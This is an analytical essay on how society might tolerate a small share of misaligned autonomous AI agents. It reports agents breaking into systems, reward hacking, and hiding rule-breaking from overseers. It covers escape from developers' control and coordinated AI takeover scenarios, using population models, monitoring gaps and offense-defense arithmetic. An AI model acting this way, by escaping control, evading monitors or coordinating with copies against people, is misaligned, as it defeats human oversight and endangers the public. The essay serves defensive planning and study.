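# Planning for a minority of deployed autonomous agents with indifferent goals

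## What planning for misaligned agents means

An AI agent is a language model or similar system that is given a goal and works toward it in a loop. It picks an action, such as running a program or sending an email, gets the result, and picks the next action. An autonomous agent takes many of these steps without a person approving each one. Most AI safety work is meant to make every such agent do what its developer and user intend. Planning for misaligned agents means assuming that this effort will partly fail, and working out what conditions would keep the damage bearable if a small share of deployed agents pursued goals that ignore people.

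An agent is misaligned when its aims differ from the ones its developer and user intended. An "aim" here is the outcome that the agent's actions keep pushing toward, even when the direct route is blocked, and it implies no feelings or self-awareness. Misalignment often begins with a gap between what people want and what they manage to specify. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* compares this to how society directs corporations. Society wants useful goods without harm, but the instruction it can give is closer to "maximize profit within the law", and some companies then pollute because paying the fine is cheaper than avoiding the harm. Similarly, AI developers reward a score they can measure, and the trained system may raise the score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*,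 a September 2026 brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists reward hacking among the ways training can produce misaligned behavior.

### Indifference, malice and malfunction

Indifferent goals are aims that give human welfare no weight. An agent with such goals harms people when they are in the way or have something useful, and otherwise leaves them alone. Bengio describes a similar condition, in which major harm may follow if people compete with an AI for resources or power, or become a resource or an obstacle themselves. This does not establish whether harm will follow in any given case.

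*Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) gives a small example from an Australian gym. It relays an August report by the broadcaster ABC about a man whose personal AI agent hacked his gym, and describes a gym-goer who lost a waitlist place to somebody else's assistant. Probably the agent's user wanted a place, the agent found a way to get one, and its goals gave no weight to the other person's loss.

A malicious agent built to hurt another gym-goer would cancel that person's booking even in a half-empty class. A malfunctioning agent might book the wrong day or cancel bookings at random, whether or not its user gained anything. An indifferent agent cancels other people's bookings only when the class is full.

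Defenders can make a decent guess at what an indifferent agent will go after, such as money, computing power, passwords and control over its own off switch. In principle, they can also steer it away from harm by making the harmless route easier, which doesn't work against a malicious agent because harm is its goal. Unlike an ordinary fault, however, a capable agent that is blocked may well look for another way.

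Real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and experts still disagree about what to call it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at the task it was given. Similarly, the computing professor Vishal Misra said in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) that the agents did what training had taught them to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. News reports often use "rogue" more loosely. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), for example, explains "goes rogue" as taking action beyond the assigned task. Planning needs a stricter definition, in which a rogue agent is a misaligned agent that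 acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

Woodward's description is compatible with indifference, because an agent can cheat at a task a human set and still give no weight to the owner of the server it breaks into. The disagreement matters most for the remedy. If lax security explains the episode, better security would have prevented it. The UN panel accepts that as the immediate lesson, but in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it also raises the worse possibility that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody chose. Such agents, it warns, may break safety rules they have understood and then cover it up. In that case, better security would help only until agents could understand it and plan around it.

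### How to count a minority

"A small share of agents" is ambiguous because one can measure the misaligned minority by number, by the resources it holds, or by capability, and these measures can give very different answers.

In a hypothetical economy, a million agents control $500 million between them, and a thousand of those agents, or 0.1%, are misaligned. If all thousand run errands with $50 each, they control $50,000, or 0.01% of the money. If one of them instead manages a $50 million purchasing account and the total stays the same, the misaligned agents are still 0.1% of the population but control about 10% of the money.

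Capability is even harder to compare, because it doesn't add up the way money does. A thousand agents that can't find a flaw in a bank's software may not match one that can. So the useful comparison is between the most capable misaligned agents and the defenses against them. Bengio makes a related point that violent people rarely cause catastrophes, partly because they are somewhat rare and partly because they lack the means. Counting them would capture only the first reason. Bengio worries that a single rogue AI with enough computing power could do a great deal of damage. If so, outnumbering it a million to one would give us little protection.

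Even small real cases show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the harm they can do. Furze also describes an attack on a government in which no more than eight agents, running in parallel over four days, compromised 85 accounts and reached more than 2,500 personnel records. Someone had built the operation from two freely downloadable agent frameworks, so the agents may have been obeying an attacker, but the case still shows what eight agents can do.

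Nobody has a good count of any of the three kinds. The closest available figure is from the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). This count doesn't show how many agents were at work, and it can't include agents that nobody noticed. It would also rise if people simply watched more closely, as they had reason to in July. The near-doubling is a warning worth taking seriously, but it is not an estimate of the minority's size.

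### What "tolerable" means

A minority of misaligned agents is tolerable only if society can absorb the steady losses they cause and the yearly chance that they cause a catastrophe is low enough to accept.

Steady losses are those that recur every year in roughly predictable amounts: fraud, stolen computing time, repair bills, lost places on waitlists. For a sense of scale, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) puts the damage from existing cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year worldwide, yet calls it "largely manageable". The figure is loose, and losses that are manageable for the world can ruin a single hospital, but the comparison suggests that societies tolerate large steady losses.

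Some alarming forecasts give much smaller dollar figures than Sourbut's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ortutay reports the damage figure from this warning as in the billions, roughly a thousandth of Sourbut's. But Amodei also said that the destruction could grow as AI becomes more powerful, and a takeover of the internet could mean attacks on power grids, water systems and banks, which belong under the other condition.

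For catastrophes, averages are the wrong tool. What matters is the chance per year and how many years society has to get through. If the yearly chance is p and stays the same, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Over 50 years:

| Yearly chance | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 39% |
| 0.1% | about 5% |
| 0.01% | about 0.5% |

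A one percent annual risk sounds tolerable for a single year but adds up to a serious risk over a working lifetime. The formula also understates the risk from AI because it assumes that p is constant, and there is little reason to expect that while AI capabilities are rising.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, offer a usable way to distinguish a loss from a catastrophe. They place twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic impact as a rough stand-in for both. A "deviation", at the low end, causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict"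 loss of control is permanent and means human extinction.

Steady losses therefore count as deviations, and the yearly-chance condition applies to anything worse. Stix and colleagues warn that their boundaries are not exact, and they decline to estimate how likely any scenario is. The UN panel's brief also gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Even with such estimates, setting an acceptable yearly chance would be partly a value judgment about how much risk people should bear in exchange for what agents produce.

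Steady losses from small, scattered incidents, even over a decade, would be poor evidence about what happens when many agents go wrong together. Agents that share a model or a training process are vulnerable to this, which is called correlated failure. The 2024 computer outage that Ortutay recalls exposed the same weakness. One faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. No attacker was involved. The disruption spread because too many organizations depended on the same few suppliers.

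### Rogue activity and loss of control

Sourbut sorts rogue activity into four kinds. Breaking in means getting unauthorized access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, much as human criminals do. Breaking out means getting past the barriers around the environment where an agent's developers are running it. Both had happened by October 2026. Sourbut describes the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". On an ordinary reading, an agent that fully escaped would be running where its developer could no longer stop it, and an infiltrating insider would misuse a position of trust within an organization. Either could produce a rogue deployment, a set of agents that run without the knowledge or permission of the organization whose computers they use.

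The distinction is useful because the two cases require different responses. Organizations already deal with break-ins every day by patching vulnerabilities and restoring systems. After a full escape, the developer can no longer shut the agent down, and other people, who may not know it exists, have to find it.

An agent could escape without causing loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. The report's 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or ...". The previous edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording explicitly covers cases in which people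 regain control but suffer severe losses, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its framework on the difference between these cases and those in which recovery is impossible. Emergency plans and spare capacity can reduce the losses when recovery is possible, but they come too late when it isn't. In some of the futures the paper treats as irrecoverable, humanity avoids extinction but stays marginalized indefinitely.

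Other definitions of loss of control are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the UN panel uses similar wording. By that standard, a society with even a few agents it couldn't stop would already have lost some control. Under the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* definition, it would not have lost control as long as regaining it remained practical. The idea of living with a misaligned minority depends on this difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes scenarios in which people cede control passively, with no system working against them, but these are largely a different problem.

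### Why plan for failure

Where it works, making agents safe in the first place is better than planning for unsafe ones. But it has to work for every developer and every copy, and it could fail in several ways. Bengio points out that knowing how to build a safe system would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. The Singapore document notes that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot switch off the copies. Stix and colleagues argue that even solving alignment would leave "pure malfunctions", failures unrelated to an agent's aims, because nobody can rule them out in advance. They conclude that society will probably become vulnerable to loss of control at some point, and must then prevent an actual loss of control indefinitely.

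Bengio argues that if an AI is far more capable than everyone defending against it, that power gap may amplify even a slight misalignment into serious harm. A plan for absorbing losses won't be much help in that case. Planning for a minority makes sense only while defenders can still find the rogue agents and act against them.

Planners have four main tools. Monitoring means watching agents' actions, accounts, payments and network traffic to find the rogue ones. Containment limits what an agent can reach, before or after it goes rogue; Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires. Economic exclusion denies rogue agents money, computing power, customers and legal identity, making it hard for them to keep operating. Defensive AI uses trusted systems to find and block attacks and repair the damage, which may be the only way to keep up with attackers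 that work at machine speed.

Other measures depend on monitoring. For example, a bank can't freeze a rogue agent's account if it takes the agent for an ordinary customer. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the AI labs moved quickly to lock things down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what the agents can do.

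## When a misaligned minority stays small

The number of rogue agents at large depends on how fast new ones appear, how fast they multiply and how fast defenders remove them. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these rates combine. It measures the minority by count, ignoring how much money or skill each agent has.

### Arrivals, growth and removal

Suppose i new rogue agents appear every day, perhaps because training went wrong somewhere. Agents already at large add more at a daily rate g, for example by stealing computing time and starting copies on it. Defenders find and shut down a fraction d of them each day. If N is the number at large, then

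daily change in N = i + gN − dN

If d is larger than g, N settles at i/(d − g), where removals equal arrivals plus growth. Otherwise N grows without limit.

Suppose 10 new rogue agents appear each day (i = 10), the existing number grows by 5% a day (g = 5%), and defenders remove 15% a day (d = 15%). The number then settles at 10/0.10, or 100 agents. If removal falls to 6%, it settles at 10/0.01, or 1,000. At 4% it never settles, and grows from zero to roughly 37,000 in a year. The number also takes longer to level off as d falls toward g. With 15% removal it gets halfway to its final level in about a week, but with 6% that takes about ten weeks, so defenders could watch it climb for months without knowing whether it would level off.

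The planners' tools act on different terms. Prevention, meaning better training and testing before release, lowers i. Economic exclusion lowers g, since an agent without money or accounts struggles to pay for more computers. Monitoring, followed by removal, raises d. Containment and defensive AI mostly lower the harm that each agent does while it is at large, though containment that stops agents from copying themselves lowers g too. Here is what a twofold improvement in each would buy:

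| Improvement | Agents, if d starts at 15% | Agents, if d starts at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prevention halves i | 50 | 500 |
| Economic exclusion halves g | 80 | about 290 |
| Monitoring and removal double d | 40 | about 140 |
| Containment and defensive AI halve the harm per agent | 100, doing half the harm | 1,000, doing half the harm |

Prevention halves the number of agents in both columns. Economic exclusion cuts it by only a fifth when removal is working well, but by about seven-tenths when removal barely outpaces growth. Economic exclusion is therefore most useful to a society with weak monitoring.

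Using one value of d for all agents is too optimistic, because some will be better at hiding. Suppose half of the new arrivals are clumsy and defenders remove 30% of those a day, while the other half are careful and defenders remove only 6%. The clumsy agents settle at 20 and the careful ones at 500, for a total of 520. With the average removal rate of 18%, the formula would have predicted a total of 77.

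*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It sets d, the rate of actual removal, to zero because OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until July 19.

### When agents help one another

The simple model treats g as fixed. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) argues that g may rise with the number of agents.

A population of misaligned agents with no steady inflow can grow only through its members' repeated attempts to break into computers and set up more agents there. During each attempt, the population loses a fraction μ of its members to defenders or exhausted budgets. A successful attempt adds κ new agents per member. If agents work alone and each succeeds with probability q, the population grows only when q is greater than μ/κ. For example, if μ = 10% and κ = 0.5, each agent needs a better than 20% chance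 of success. Population size doesn't affect this threshold, because ten thousand agents gain and lose members at the same percentage rates as ten.

Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, in which each extra level of depth multiplies the work. If the agents pool their discoveries, a bigger group can search deeper, so its chance of success rises, though with diminishing returns. This can create a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows rapidly, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

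The same thing can happen to a population that looks stable. If i stays at 10 and d at 15%, but g starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point for every 100 rogue agents, the number still settles at 100, where g is 5%. But there is now a second balance point at 1,000, above which the number keeps growing. A faulty update that turned a thousand agents rogue in one day would cross it. In the simpler model, the same burst fades within a couple of months. A sustained increase in arrivals is also more dangerous. Above about 30 a day, the number never settles, whereas in the simpler model 30 a day would lead to a stable 300 agents.

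This straight-line rule makes takeoff easier than Crawley and Tanaka's curve does, because their curve flattens out as a group's success rate approaches 100%. In their version, a population can't take off at any size if μ is greater than κ. They also assume that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and that it never runs short of computers to take over. Relaxing either assumption would make takeoff harder. They call the theory a toy and don't expect precise predictions from it, but it still implies that a safety test on a handful of agents can't show that a deployment of thousands is safe. They propose enlarging populations step by step in controlled environments, and re-estimating the critical size for each new generation of models.

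### Taylor's coalition argument

A misaligned minority's share of resources stays small only if its resources can't keep growing faster than everyone else's, however few agents it has. If unaligned AIs held 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew 20% a year while everyone else's grew 10%, they would hold half the total after about 53 years.

There is a mathematical reason to hope that it can't. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, considers games in which many players choose actions at the same time and the rules then divide a fixed pie among them. No share is negative and the shares always add up to one. Some unknown fact about the world may affect the division, but the rules treat all players alike. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. For k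 = 100 the proof goes like this:

1. The opposing coalition has 1% of the players and some policy for choosing its actions, possibly a random one.
2. The other 99% split into 99 groups of the same size as that coalition.
3. Each group chooses its actions by the same policy, rolling its own dice.
4. The rules treat all 100 groups alike, so each can expect a hundredth of the pie.
5. The 99 groups together can expect 99%.

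The majority doesn't need to know the hidden fact. If the minority's policy happens to suit that fact, the 99 copies of the policy do too. The proof also holds if the minority spies on the majority, which Taylor thinks would be easier than the reverse. Members of the majority only have to coordinate within groups no bigger than the minority.

The theorem guarantees only a proportional share. In some games, a bare majority can take nearly everything. For example, if the whole prize goes to players who pick the most popular of a thousand options, 51% of the players can agree on one at random, and outsiders will almost never guess it. In other games, the majority does much worse. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that a coalition of just under two-thirds may be unable to get more than half.

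Applying this to the real world requires assumptions that may not hold. The majority has to know what a policy is to copy it. Taylor also points out that the right way to gain resources depends on one's position, so a group would have to copy a way of responding to circumstances rather than a list of actions. In these games, the resources being divided also can't be destroyed, so nobody can gain by threatening to destroy them.

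### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the argument to AI. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that captures about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which they need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. If the assumption holds, humans can split into 99 groups that each do about as well as the AI, and should end up with about 99% of the influence.

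It is easy to believe that aligned AIs can copy an unaligned AI's plans for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and pay the profits into its owner's account. There are other strategies that only a majority can copy. For example, an agent might do business mainly with others that share its values. A majority can copy this from a minority because it has at least as many potential partners, but a minority can't copy it from a majority.

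The majority can also do more than imitate the minority. In a summary of the essay posted in its comment thread, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that humans could simply coordinate to shut unaligned systems down. A proportional share is therefore the result when the majority only imitates the minority.

### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail but still thinks it is a good enough approximation to act on. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, sorted most of the eleven into groups.

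Some goals are easier to pursue than others, and Christiano considers alignment the most important case. If developers can build smart AIs but only ones that want paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Institutions might have a similar bias toward goals they can measure, and it may be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology than a subtle one. AIs with explicit goals could also unite around a compromise between them, while humans who want to keep their options open need governments and contracts to coordinate. Christiano expects lotteries, voting and fair division to solve most of this coordination problem. Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the failures on the list, replied that coordination could be hard.

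Humans also want things besides influence, and they have needs that machines don't, such as staying alive. They want to keep talking to each other, which leaves them open to manipulation, and changing an owner's mind can redirect an AI built to do whatever that owner wants. Most people would also rather spend money than save all of it for the long run. If unaligned AIs hold 1% of resources and put everything into future influence, while humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AIs end up with about 9% of the influence. The law may also put humans at a disadvantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls it a fundamental asymmetry that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI doesn't.

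The remaining cases drop the assumption that resources can't be destroyed. One percent of agents could threaten to wreck the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% can't make the same threat because they would be threatening themselves. Reckless agents can also take gambles that careful ones can't. Suppose a scheme has an even chance of quadrupling an agent's resources, but otherwise wipes them out and causes an accident that kills a million people. The scheme doubles the agent's expected resources, so an agent with indifferent goals may well go ahead, whereas a human group would also have to weigh the deaths.

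With indifferent agents, these last failures and human fragility matter most. (Finnveden left out two items, changing values across generations and the possibility that we live in a simulation, which hardly bear on coping with rogue agents in the next few years.) An indifferent agent doesn't want to destroy anything, but it has no reason to avoid destruction that spares what it uses. It needs electricity, chips and networks, and Christiano notes that this dependence on complex infrastructure may be a liability for machines. Its most credible threats are therefore ones that would hurt people and spare data centers, such as an engineered plague. Society can't counter such a threat by making the same one, so it has to prepare in advance to limit the damage.

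Christiano doesn't consider recklessness a big problem, because he thinks killing everyone on purpose is much easier than doing it by accident, and people trying to do so are rare but not rare enough to make accidents the greater risk. Wei Dai answered that some people do want everyone dead and could build AIs with that goal, and Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage. Christiano's reasoning is about extinction, however. An accident that kills a million people is far easier to cause than one that kills everybody, so recklessness deserves more weight when planning for catastrophes of that size.

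### Can people copy what they don't understand?

Wei Dai also doubted that the copying would work, because an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that humans can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than watching and imitating it.

Wei Dai asked how an aligned AI could compete with an unaligned one if the unaligned AI is planning toward a fixed goal and the aligned one is only carrying out its user's short-term wishes. Christiano answered that those wishes can be broad. A user can ask for influence to use later, and even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for plans that are useful for many different goals.

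Christiano added that a user and an AI who both appreciate these arguments should do no worse than if they had copied the unaligned AI's strategy. If the user expects the resources that others are gathering to be more useful, the user's AI can gather those instead. Wei Dai compared the user's position to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can only respond by handing every move to another AI that plays to win.

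The chess example is a serious objection, at least for contests that move too fast for people to follow. It doesn't show that the majority would lose, since the majority could keep up by letting its own AIs act freely. But people would then give up a lot of control, perhaps permanently. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, warns that if people insist on AIs that follow simple orders predictably, those AIs may lose to a rogue superintelligence. If people hand power to stronger AIs instead, they may have to keep doing so indefinitely in case another rogue AI is hiding somewhere. A minority of modest capability wouldn't force that choice, which is one more reason to measure the minority by capability as well as by resources.

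### What one percent could mean

The coalition argument starts with humans already holding 99% of resources. Shah was a little confused about how that would happen, because he usually worried about scenarios in which unaligned AIs get the majority. He could imagine it if several groups advanced gradually and had mostly solved alignment, but still let a few unaligned AIs slip through.

A low rate of misalignment would not guarantee that the misaligned minority stays small. Suppose a million agents run on 100 different models, with 10,000 agents on each. If 1% of every model's runs go wrong, 10,000 misaligned agents are scattered among aligned copies of the same models. If one model goes wrong in all of its runs, the total is still 10,000, but these agents share a flaw and probably their aims, and everyone who relied on that model is in trouble at the same time. Such a failure could add enough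 misaligned agents at once to push their population past its critical size.

Real market shares are also less equal. If every model has a 1% chance of going wrong completely and one of them runs 40% of all agents, the average misaligned share is still 1%. But there is a 1% chance that at least 40% of agents are misaligned together, which is too large a share to tolerate.

When one whole model is misaligned, cleanup is easier in one respect, because its developer can remove all 10,000 agents at once by withdrawing the model, unless it is open-weight or the agents have already moved elsewhere. When the misaligned agents are scattered across every model, withdrawing the models would also switch off 990,000 sound agents.

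Most evidence on how similar models are concerns shared mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about shared aims. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that correlated failure makes backup agents unreliable, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures the effect. Ten copies of a model bet against one another on the answers to 50 questions, and their errors overlapped so much that together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone.

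Mixing models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. In the same experiments, the overlap between different models' errors implied that ten of them would be about as useful as 2.2 independent forecasters. Similar overlap would weaken plans to have AIs check each other. If each monitor misses one rogue action in ten, ten independent monitors would all miss only one in ten billion, while two would both miss one in a hundred. Errors in monitoring may not overlap in the same way as errors in forecasting, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

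Buying from more companies may not solve it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, and that the problem is worse among larger models and among models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which put AI agents into financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds in other fields. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

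These measurements are less reliable than they look. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can virtually disappear depending on what the analyst assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. For instance, two good models will both get easy questions right, which doesn't indicate a shared defect. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. There is a stronger case that copies of a single model will fail together, because they are the same program, though even they may misbehave only in certain situations.

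### Winning by numbers

Agents that fail together may also act together. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated.

The argument depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and running it takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^16 seconds, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, or roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, and their numbers might reach the billions. They wouldn't need bodies, since they could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and set up servers that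 nobody could shut down.

Karnofsky doesn't think it helps much if many companies and governments have their own AI. A balance of power protects people only if some of the AIs are on their side. If AIs collectively want something different from humans and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on how the numbers and resources of all AIs compare with those of all humans. Christiano described a similar danger in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. In his bad case, there are ten bad employees for every human being, and machines do almost all the important thinking and probably run the militaries too.

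Both arguments assume that misaligned AIs are the majority. One percent of Karnofsky's 300 million copies would still outnumber the active and reserve forces of the US military, but they would face 297 million copies that were working for somebody else. Humans would be in a far better position, as long as those 297 million stayed loyal. Loyal copies are also a reason not to have very few AIs. Karnofsky suggests that if people ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers, a single escaped AI would have little competition for the rest, and could hack into servers, copy itself and make money to rent more. In the simple model, a drastic cut in the use of AI would lower i but might raise g.

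A year with few incidents would be weak evidence that the other 99% are loyal. In Karnofsky's scenario, misaligned AIs cause only scattered incidents while they wait for a chance to act together, much as people in an unhappy country may delay a revolt until it could succeed. A count of rogue agents leaves out misaligned agents that are still doing their jobs. How many of those agents would ever defect depends partly on what they could expect to gain.

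The main counterargument is that separate AI systems may have no good reason to trust one another. To cooperate, they would have to share a goal or strike a bargain, and each would have to risk exposure by relying on promises it couldn't check. They also belong to different owners, who have good reason to watch them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, but an investigator could write to them posing as a fellow conspirator, and their overseers could read the emails. Anything that let an AI verify another AI's intentions would probably help human overseers verify them too.

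This reply is quite convincing for AIs that different companies have trained for different purposes. It is weaker for copies of one model, which may not need to exchange promises if they reason alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that in coordination games, language models were far better than people at settling on the same action but far worse at choosing different ones. Those games are very different from a conspiracy, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did coordinate, using a message board they had set up themselves. An investigator posing as a conspirator could infiltrate a board like that, but there would be no messages to intercept if copies settled on the same action without communicating.

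## Whether trusted AI systems can hold off rogue ones

A loyal majority of AI agents protects people only if it has enough resources to stop the others. How much is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the number of units of resources a defender needs to cancel each unit an attacker uses in a given field. Suppose rogue agents hold 1% of the world's resources and use all of it on attacks. To cancel those attacks, the majority would need 3% of the world's resources if the balance is 3, and all of its own 99% if the balance is 99.

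The term has looser meanings too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are, and argues that scoring the balance is less useful than finding ways to shift it toward defense. That is good advice for policymakers, but whether a society can live with rogue agents depends partly on which side is ahead and how that changes as both sides get better AI.

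### When both sides try harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can shift even when both sides raise their spending by the same proportion. Its simplest example is a border wall. Attackers can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so covering all of it is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan relied on the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have defended itself notably better.

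They find the same effect in a model of software security. A program has N flaws that nobody knows about yet. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so it can expect to have A × (1 − D/N) usable ones. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
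|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because two random searches rarely find the same flaw. Once each side has found half the flaws, further effort helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain for it to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern, but there the defender doesn't need complete coverage. In their example, a front has ten points with room for one unit of troops at each, and attackers need a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has two units, about 1.2 attacking units get through. If each has five, none do, even though the defender has filled only half the front.

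Better AI tools act like extra effort by both attackers and defenders. So, all else equal, AI should make software less secure for a while and more secure later. In September 2026, Crowdfund Insider reported that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was similarly optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and saw the transition as the main problem.

The model also gives a rough idea of how bad the transition could be. If the defender finds r flaws for every one the attacker finds, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks at N/(4r), out of N in total. With 100 flaws, that peak is 25 when effort is equal, about 6 when the defender is ahead four to one, and a quarter of one flaw at 99 to one. But if the rogue agents spend all they have, a majority with 99% of the world's resources gets a 99-to-one lead only by spending everything on security. If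 it spends 1%, effort is about equal.

Two of the model's assumptions favor defenders. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers and their AI agents keep adding, and it treats a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful long-run outcome depends on companies investing in defense. A hospital, for example, remains exposed to a flaw its supplier has found until it installs the patch.

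Another assumption, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, favors attackers. Similar tools may find similar flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender. Similar AI models make poor backups for one another as monitors, but their similarity is useful here because a trusted model would tend to find the flaws that a rogue copy of it was about to exploit.

### Patching, intercepting and guarding a bottleneck

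The defender catches up in these models because enough spending can close every gap. Missile defense is probably different, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship that fires too many at once will have them getting in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, 4% of the missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000, so scaling up both sides keeps helping the attacker.

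Catching rogue agents one at a time is like missile defense, in that each attempt has to be stopped separately. If monitoring misses 4% of attempted break-ins, ten times as many attempts will lead to ten times as many successful break-ins, even if monitoring also grows tenfold. Patching a flaw, by contrast, stops every attempt that depends on it.

Defense is hardest when there are many gaps and an attacker needs only one. If a company has 100 servers exposed to the internet and each has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. A bottleneck that every attacker has to pass through is much easier to defend. Nuclear weapons have one, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Guarding that material is therefore a large part of keeping bombs from terrorists, and it doesn't require monitoring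 everyone who studies physics.

In some fields, even a big lead in capability may not help defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. A very good model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology currently favors offense, and warns that AI could increase that advantage.

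### The arithmetic of rare disasters

How many rogue agents are too many depends on the worst thing one of them can do. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 rogue agents are at large all year and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 9.5%. Over 50 years it is more than 99%. If each agent's chance is 1 in a million instead, the yearly risk is about 0.1%.

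The calculation also works in reverse. If people decide to accept a yearly risk of 0.1%, it gives the largest number of rogue agents they can tolerate:

| Each agent's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe | Yearly risk from 1,000 agents | Most agents for a yearly risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 0.001% | 100,000 |

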